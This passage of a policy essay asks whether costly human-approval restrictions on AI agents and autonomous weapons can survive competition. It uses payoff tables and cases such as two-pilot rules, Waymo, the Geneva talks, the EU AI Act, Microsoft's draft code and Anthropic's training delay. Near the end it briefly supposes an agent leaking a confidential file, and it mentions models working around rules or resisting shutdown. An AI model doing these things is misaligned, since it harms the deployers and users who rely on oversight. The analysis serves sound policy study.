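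As premise 4 predicts, a supplier that insisted on a restriction lost ground to a rival with looser terms. The customer imposed this loss, not a rival army or a better weapon, and did so while American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. The June memorandum extends the principle to other suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

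Anthropic's objection also depended on how good AI is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were too unreliable for them. He offered to help improve their reliability. If models become reliable enough, this reason for the restriction will disappear, as premise 3 would lead us to expect.

### Why fully autonomous weapons remain rare

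The Cipher Brief's piece on Ukraine expects people to lose direct control but acknowledges that full autonomy is rare there. Most systems have a person in or on the loop and use autonomy for navigation, collision avoidance or the last stretch of an attack. Semafor's report of drones choosing targets when jammed may describe a recent change or use a looser definition of autonomy. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a given attack.

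Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. A rule that people must approve attacks falls under human oversight, so lifting it would leave the other seven kinds in place.

The technical problems are worst for the small, cheap drones that dominate in Ukraine. The best object-recognition software performs roughly 30% worse on hardware that fits such a drone than in the laboratory, and models that reason about images are too slow. Enemies also try to fool the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

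Organisations can be just as slow. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered hundreds. In 2024 the captain of an American warship facing attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of these barriers. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted cheap camera drones, and later fibre-optic ones, but set aside their doubts when they needed to hold territory. Slow adoption in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that limits on autonomy would survive a major war.

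Armies can also make human approval faster. Pilots told Steckler they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The longer wait came from stricter rules, not from the technology. Cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes removes more than 90% of the delay while still leaving the decision to a person.

Many commanders want to keep making that decision themselves. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the US Army's special operations forces, told senators in May 2026 that AI is "not a replacement for human decision-making". Commanders are responsible for what their weapons do, so a weapon that usually performs better but sometimes attacks the wrong people may be worth less to them than its average results suggest.

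In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses a mistake made in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers when its snipers reported enemy movement. The machine-gun team confirmed the report, and radio intercepts supported it. Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

This was a human error, so by itself it doesn't show that a machine would have done worse, and Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. Ramos's argument is that close combat on the ground requires an understanding of intentions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't supply the understanding needed to tell these apart. If that is right, restricting autonomy in such places won't sacrifice much more military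 advantage as AI improves. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

Restriction might prevent more harm as systems get faster, because it could help prevent accidental escalation. Suppose two navies' systems each respond to the other's last move with slightly more force. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each response, ten responses from each side take more than three hours, which leaves time for a telephone call. If each response takes one second, the whole exchange takes 20 seconds. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that deploying systems that can't grasp context could lead to inadvertent escalation. Better judgement would reduce this danger, but greater speed alone would increase it.

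### Whether an enemy's choice forces one's own

The British official may be right that adversaries won't care about human control, but that doesn't settle what Britain should do. The Cipher Brief's second piece argues more carefully that if one side lets machines complete the whole cycle from observing to acting, human review on the other side is both a safeguard and a disadvantage. The author limits this argument to situations where speed decides the outcome, and finds the argument much easier to accept for cyber defence than for lethal force.

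The table shows whether an army gains or loses, on balance, by removing people from three kinds of decision.

| Decision | If the enemy keeps people in control | If the enemy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles and drones | Gain | Gain |
| Choosing whom or what to attack | Probably a loss | Depends on the fight |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Loss | Loss |

The case for automating missile defence hardly depends on the enemy's policy on autonomy, because a missile arrives just as fast whether a person or a program launched it. Mistakes also usually do less harm, because the targets are objects in the air, though an interceptor could still hit a friendly aircraft.

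When an army restricts autonomy in choosing targets, the effect can depend heavily on whether its enemy does the same. Suppose two drone crews are hunting each other, and each needs two minutes to strike after spotting the other. If one crew cuts this to ten seconds, the other will usually lose. But if the target is a bridge, waiting ten minutes for approval puts the attacker at almost no disadvantage, even if the enemy requires no approval. An army can also defend against autonomous attackers without copying them, by adding interceptors or moving its crews to safer positions.

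The line between attack and defence is often unclear. Steckler asks whether a Ukrainian unit that attacks to drive back advancing Russians is acting offensively or defensively. An exemption for defence could therefore cover much of a war. Yet an army that carries out fewer strikes per day than its enemy isn't necessarily losing. In Steckler's judgement, AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success.

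Automating nuclear launches because an enemy has done so would be a mistake. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike gains little by responding within seconds, and could start a nuclear war over a false alarm. A hasty response is even more dangerous if the enemy's launches are automated, because the enemy's system may misread it. The pressure to automate would grow if better AI made hidden missiles easier to find, since the country might fear losing them before its leaders could decide whether to launch, but it could hide the missiles better instead.

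### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The countries belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

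The countries did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the text says "develop". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a stronger text in 2028 as well.

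A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They must also decide which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. These rules could still permit interceptors such as Octopus, where requiring human approval leads to the most deaths, but would forbid drones that hunt soldiers on their own.

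The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Avengers and Maven only propose targets, so a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover them, even if the people approving the targets have only seconds to review each one.

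## What can keep a costly restriction in place

Countries are drafting common rules in Geneva partly because an army that restricts its weapons may give its enemies an advantage if they don't do the same. Companies that deploy AI agents face a similar problem with their competitors. But a restriction that causes large losses can still last if whoever keeps it can bear them or would lose even more by dropping it.

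### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, each earns a profit of 100 a year, and each has people approve its agents' actions. If one firm drops approval while its rival keeps it, that firm can cut prices and win business worth 30 in profit, but it also has more accidents, which cost it 10. If both drop approval, neither wins business from the other, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each still pays for its accidents. The table shows one firm's profit.

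| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 100 | 70 |
| Firm drops approval | 120 | 90 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 20 more by dropping approval. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 90 each instead of 100, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This isn't necessarily bad for society, since customers pay less. But suppose each firm without approval also causes 25 in harm to outsiders. The next table shows how various changes would affect the firm's gain of 20.

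| Change | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Firms pay for half of the harm to outsiders | 7.5 |
| Firms pay for all of the harm to outsiders | −5 |
| Fine of 100, regulator catches one breach in ten | 10 |
| Fine of 100, regulator catches three breaches in ten | −10 |
| Distrustful customers cut the business won from 30 to 8 | −2 |

Liability, fines and distrust keep a restriction in place only if they are strong enough. If courts can trace only half of the harm to the firm that caused it, both firms still drop the approval requirement. Distrust also works only if customers can tell how much freedom a firm gives its agents. For this, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe how an agent behaves.

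A contract that courts enforce would also solve the problem. The firms could then choose only between earning 100 a year each with approval and 90 each without it, so both would keep approval. Even an unenforceable promise may hold if a breach leads the rival to drop approval too. The firm that breaks the promise gains 20 a year until its rival notices, then earns 10 a year less than it did before the breach. If the rival notices after three months, the firm gains 5 and loses it over the next six months. If the rival takes three years to notice, the firm gains 60 and takes six years to lose it. Inspections can therefore make a promise credible by shortening the time a breach goes unnoticed.

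### When the payoff outgrows the penalty

Now suppose each new generation of agents doubles the business a firm can win by dropping approval. Accidents still cost 10, and the law imposes an expected penalty of 30.

| Business won by dropping approval | Gain without a penalty | Gain with the penalty | Profit of a firm that keeps approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −10 | 70 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
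| 120 | 110 | 80 | −20 |

The penalty deters firms only in the first generation. The last column shows when the restriction goes from costly to unsustainable. Owners who care about safety can keep requiring approval while it leaves them a profit of 70 or 40, but a firm that loses 20 a year will eventually close. How long a firm can keep the restriction on its own depends on its profits as well as the restriction's cost.

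A penalty keeps pace with the payoff from dropping approval if the regulator confiscates whatever business the firm won by doing so. The firm then always ends up 10 worse off, because it still has the accidents. If the regulator catches only one breach in four, it has to take four times what the firm won. Withdrawing a licence also keeps pace fairly well, because the firm loses its whole business, which is worth more when agents are more capable.

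A firm's liability rises and falls with the harm its agents do, so it stops giving the firm a reason to keep a restriction that no longer prevents much harm. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm worth 1,000 has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in harm, the expected harm is 100 and the expected payout is only 10. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to preserve existing liability but says it can't ensure safety alone, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the incentives are misaligned.

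### How quickly competition selects for looser control

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour looser control even if most people prefer caution. Companies that hand more decisions to AI grow faster, others copy them, and the cautious ones lose influence, without anyone having to intend it.

How fast unrestricted firms gain market share depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with 5% of a market. If their sales grow by a factor of 1.2 each year relative to those of restricted firms, they need about 16 years to reach half the market. If the factor is 2, they need just over four years. In the slow case, regulators have time to respond, and possibly also to reconsider whether the restriction is worth keeping.

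Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI often treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so if there is pressure for agents to exist, they expect extremely agentic systems almost at once. Grace argues instead that such pressures are finite and that ordinary obstacles can outweigh them. This doesn't refute Hendrycks, but it makes the disagreement about how strong the pressures are relative to the obstacles.

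Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that looser control is an advantage. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulators can add penalties where the market's own are too weak. In the two-firm game, a firm that loosens control would then lose more from accidents than it gains in business. Their view is most convincing when accidents are visible and customers know whom to blame, and less so when the damage appears years later or falls on strangers.

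### Why airliners kept their second pilot

Large airliners still fly with two pilots, although autopilots handle most of the cruise. European rules require two for every jet and for any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and eventually letting one pilot fly the whole way. EASA's research on the proposal had been under way since 2021, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" to today's crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with a single pilot in cruise.

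*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains what a second pilot contributes. In one of its Airbus simulator sessions, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, and existing sensors can't match a colleague's accuracy. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, so waking the other pilot in an emergency is a poor substitute for having them awake in the cockpit.

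Not every result favoured two pilots. In another experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting shortly before. But few crews took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out. The researchers also couldn't judge some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, because manufacturers had given no details of them.

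The burden of proof was on the manufacturers, who had to show EASA that one pilot is as safe as two, and the evidence fell short. That burden keeps the restriction in place when nobody knows how much harm it prevents. Pilots, organised in the European Cockpit Association, also defend the restriction. FLYER reports that the association said the finding "could not be clearer".

The rule may also cost airlines less than a pilot's salary suggests, because one restriction can remove the profit from lifting another. Airlines would let pilots sleep in turns so that they could carry fewer of them on long flights, but separate rules limit how long each pilot may be on duty. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators would extend those limits, so they expected no economic benefit for now, though they did expect airlines to pay for new procedures and training.

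### Why taxis lost their safety drivers

Companies that developed driverless taxis began with a safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. That month it published a safety record covering 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019 and another 65,000 without them. The record included 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of them only in simulation. When a safety driver took over, Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done without help, so the restriction gave the company evidence about whether it was still needed.

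Having a human in the driver's seat did not guarantee safety. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Uber ended its Arizona tests, but a better response to such an accident could be to make the driver more attentive or improve the car. Waymo's later record suggests that improving the car worked. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and its researchers estimated that the cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

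Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, lost permission to operate without drivers in California in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the industry as one where safer companies did better. The penalty was about as large as Cruise's whole business, so a bigger market for driverless taxis would not have made it easier to ignore.

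A second pilot also adds much less to each customer's fare than a safety driver does. Suppose a second pilot costs an airline $300 an hour on a flight with 150 passengers. Removing that pilot would save each passenger $2 an hour. A safety driver who costs $30 an hour and carries one customer at a time adds $30 an hour to that customer's fare. A taxi company that keeps its safety drivers pays for both the technology and the labour it was supposed to replace, so it hardly has a viable business.

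Taxi companies can also collect evidence faster than airlines. If an accident normally happens once in N trips, a company needs about 3N trips without one to be 95% confident that its own rate is no higher. Road deaths in the United States happen about once in 80 million miles, so a taxi company would need around 240 million miles without a death. A thousand taxis, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in four years. If fatal airline accidents happen once in five million flights, an airline would need 15 million flights without one, which would take a thousand aircraft making two flights a day about 20 years. Taxi companies can learn from minor collisions in the meantime, and each of their failures puts far fewer people at risk.

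The taxi companies could also move to places with fewer rules. When California stopped Uber's tests of self-driving cars in 2016 because the company had no permit, Uber moved the cars to Arizona. A taxi can make money within one city, but a long-haul airliner needs permission at both ends of its route. Permission from one country would therefore be of little use to an airline that wants to fly with a single pilot.

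EASA leaves a way for the two-pilot rule to end, which resembles Waymo's. Manufacturers can install a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew and eases their work, and collect data while two pilots are still flying. If AI improved enough for this equipment to detect incapacitation and check decisions as well as a second pilot does, most of the case for requiring one would be gone. We therefore can't conclude from the rule's survival so far that it would last if AI became much more capable.

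### Valuable technologies that people held back

People have passed up benefits out of caution in many fields besides airline safety. Grace lists technologies that people seem to have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Whether or not the ban was wise, it lasted for decades despite the large benefit a vaccine could have brought.

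Human genetic engineering is the closest parallel to the competition in premise 4. Grace expects it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Shared disapproval can evidently achieve some of what a treaty would, at least where breaches are easy to recognise.

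AI Impacts has collected such cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. Under premise 3, a self-interested deployer would ignore such harm. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, which would make forgoing it one of the costliest examples of restraint. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

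These examples show that a restriction can last even when it means giving up a lot of value, but we can't use them to estimate how often restrictions last. Grace and AI Impacts were looking for cases of restraint, so their lists don't include technologies that people adopted despite serious worries. Who would receive the value also matters more than how large it is. Cooling the planet would benefit people everywhere, including those who paid nothing towards it, whereas a company that lets its agents work unsupervised keeps much of the gain.

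Restrictions on AI agents also apply to a technology that already exists. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules which prevent innovation are much easier to maintain than rules which stop an existing technology from spreading. Once a technology exists, others can copy the design and see what it is good for. People can break a rule that an agent must wait for approval by changing a setting, whereas breaking a ban on human cloning requires difficult research. Rules on today's agents may be more like speed limits, which many drivers break but which still slow traffic.

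Restrictions on developing new kinds of agents might be easier to maintain. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, want governments to keep AI as a tool under human control and prevent the development of systems that could replace people altogether. Aguirre has proposed hard limits on the computing power used to train and run a model. Such limits apply to a small number of companies with large data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than millions of users who set their own agents' permissions. But the limits would also affect systems that only give advice, since the same computing power could train those. The lost output could be very large, and RAND's Tool World gives an idea of how much safety the limits would have to provide to justify it.

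Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They objected most to agents that can write and run their own code without preset limits. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Their position still allows partly autonomous agents, so it would give up fewer benefits than a return to pure tools. But Mitchell's later work on tired overseers, described above, implies that keeping a person involved won't be enough unless that person can judge what the agent is doing.

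### Europe's oversight duty and Microsoft's draft code

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in courts and schools. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, and override or reverse what it does. A person doesn't generally have to approve every action, so monitoring the system and intervening when needed can satisfy the requirement. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

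In the two-firm game, a law like this removes much of the advantage of loosening first. It covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, so a foreign rival can't undercut a European firm there by ignoring it. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the maximum doesn't depend on how much the company gains from the breach. If a breach raised its profit by 10% of turnover, even a certain fine of 3% would not deter it, though an order to withdraw the system from the market might.

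The duty hasn't taken effect yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also notes that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, so many companies could leave an agent unsupervised without breaching this duty. A coding agent used for ordinary business software is a likely example.

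Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents even where it applies. Its drafters assumed that a system's risks change little after release and that each company's responsibilities are clear. But an agent may take on new tools and tasks every day, and the model, the software around it and the final service may come from three different companies. Enforcement also needs technical experts, whom governments struggle to hire. In the game, too few inspectors lower the chance of catching a breach, which weakens the penalty even if the law stays the same.

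Microsoft is trying to write a restriction into its models' behaviour. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

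A rule like this barely reduces an agent's usefulness if the rules seldom conflict with the task, but the loss may grow as tasks get longer. Suppose one step in 1,000 can't go ahead without breaking a rule. A ten-step task then fails about 1% of the time, but a 1,000-step task fails about 63% of the time. Microsoft could avoid most of these failures if its agents asked a person for permission or found a permitted alternative. Customers might also pay extra for a model that never bypasses their security settings, which would make the code a selling point.

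### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for slower AI development and describes steps Anthropic was taking alone. The company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait at all leading companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

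The waiting period restricts what AI agents may do, and its cost depends on how fast AI improves. A 14-day wait takes up about 8% of the time between models if a company trains a better one every six months, and 47% if it trains one every month. Researchers can use the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the benefit of the improvement. But that benefit should also grow if models get better at research, so the waiting period is one of the clearest cases where we would expect premise 2 to be true.

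In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, about 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
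| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |

The six-week delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and all of the estimates are very uncertain. Even so, they suggest that a restriction can sound large but slow progress only a little. Such a restriction is easier to keep in place, but it also prevents less harm.

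Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a 14-day wait uses up about a sixth of the lead, and a 90-day wait uses up all of it. This may explain why Anthropic adopted the short wait on its own but wants a law for the long one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. By Häggström's count, 14 days for each of six further generations of models would add only 84 days before people lose control.

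Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted at second hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described the same competitive pressure in an open letter (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown, but did not yet ask for the slowdown itself.

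Amodei thinks competition can also strengthen restrictions. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps approval would attract better staff, and if they were worth more than 20 a year to it, it would no longer gain by dropping approval. This effect could plausibly protect practices that cost little, but to protect an expensive one, it would have to grow along with the value of autonomy.

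Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The post also notes that outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Rivals have little reason to match a restriction they can't verify.

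Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators into their companies, which should help with verification. Amodei compared this kind of monitoring to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator can expose a breach sooner, but somebody else has to make the breach unprofitable. Amodei's proposed law would partly do this by letting the government block the training or release of a dangerous model.

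### Limiting only irreversible actions

A restriction needs less protection if it holds the agent back less. A deployer could let an agent work freely and require approval only for actions that can't be undone, such as sending money or publishing a customer's records. In Anthropic's data on agents, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

The earlier ratio was 1 + h/t, where h is approval time and t is machine time. If a person approves only a share v of an agent's steps, the ratio becomes 1 + vh/t. The table compares approving every step with approving 0.8% of them, when each approval takes ten minutes.

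| Machine time per step | Gain in speed from dropping approval of every step | Gain in speed from dropping approval of 0.8% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 minute | 11 times | 1.08 times |
| 6 seconds | 101 times | 1.8 times |

The narrow limit still becomes more burdensome as the agent gets faster, but the agent must be 125 times as fast to create the same burden. Under the narrow limit, an agent that takes one minute per step would ask for approval about four times in a working day instead of every few minutes, so the reviewer is more likely to read each request carefully. If mistakes on the other steps are easy to reverse, the deployer gives up little protection by not reviewing those steps.

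However, someone has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but an agent that has read it may later leak the contents in a harmless-looking message. A thousand small purchases may each be easy to refund but together bankrupt a company before anyone adds them up. Deployers can reduce these risks without having a person follow every step, by capping total spending, keeping backups and delaying deletions.

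Irreversible actions can be far more common outside software. An agent that pays invoices does something hard to reverse in almost every task, and a weapon does so every time it hits a person. In such work, limiting irreversible actions gives up nearly as much value as limiting every action that matters, because nearly all of those actions are irreversible.

Where the narrow limit fits, it is much easier to enforce by law than approval of every action. In the two-firm game, a firm gains 20 by dropping approval of every action, so a fine of 100 deters it only if the regulator catches more than one breach in five. If the firm gains only 2 by dropping the narrow limit, the regulator needs to catch just over one in fifty. If that gain doubles with each generation of agents, it reaches 16 after three generations, and a regulator that catches one breach in five can still deter firms.
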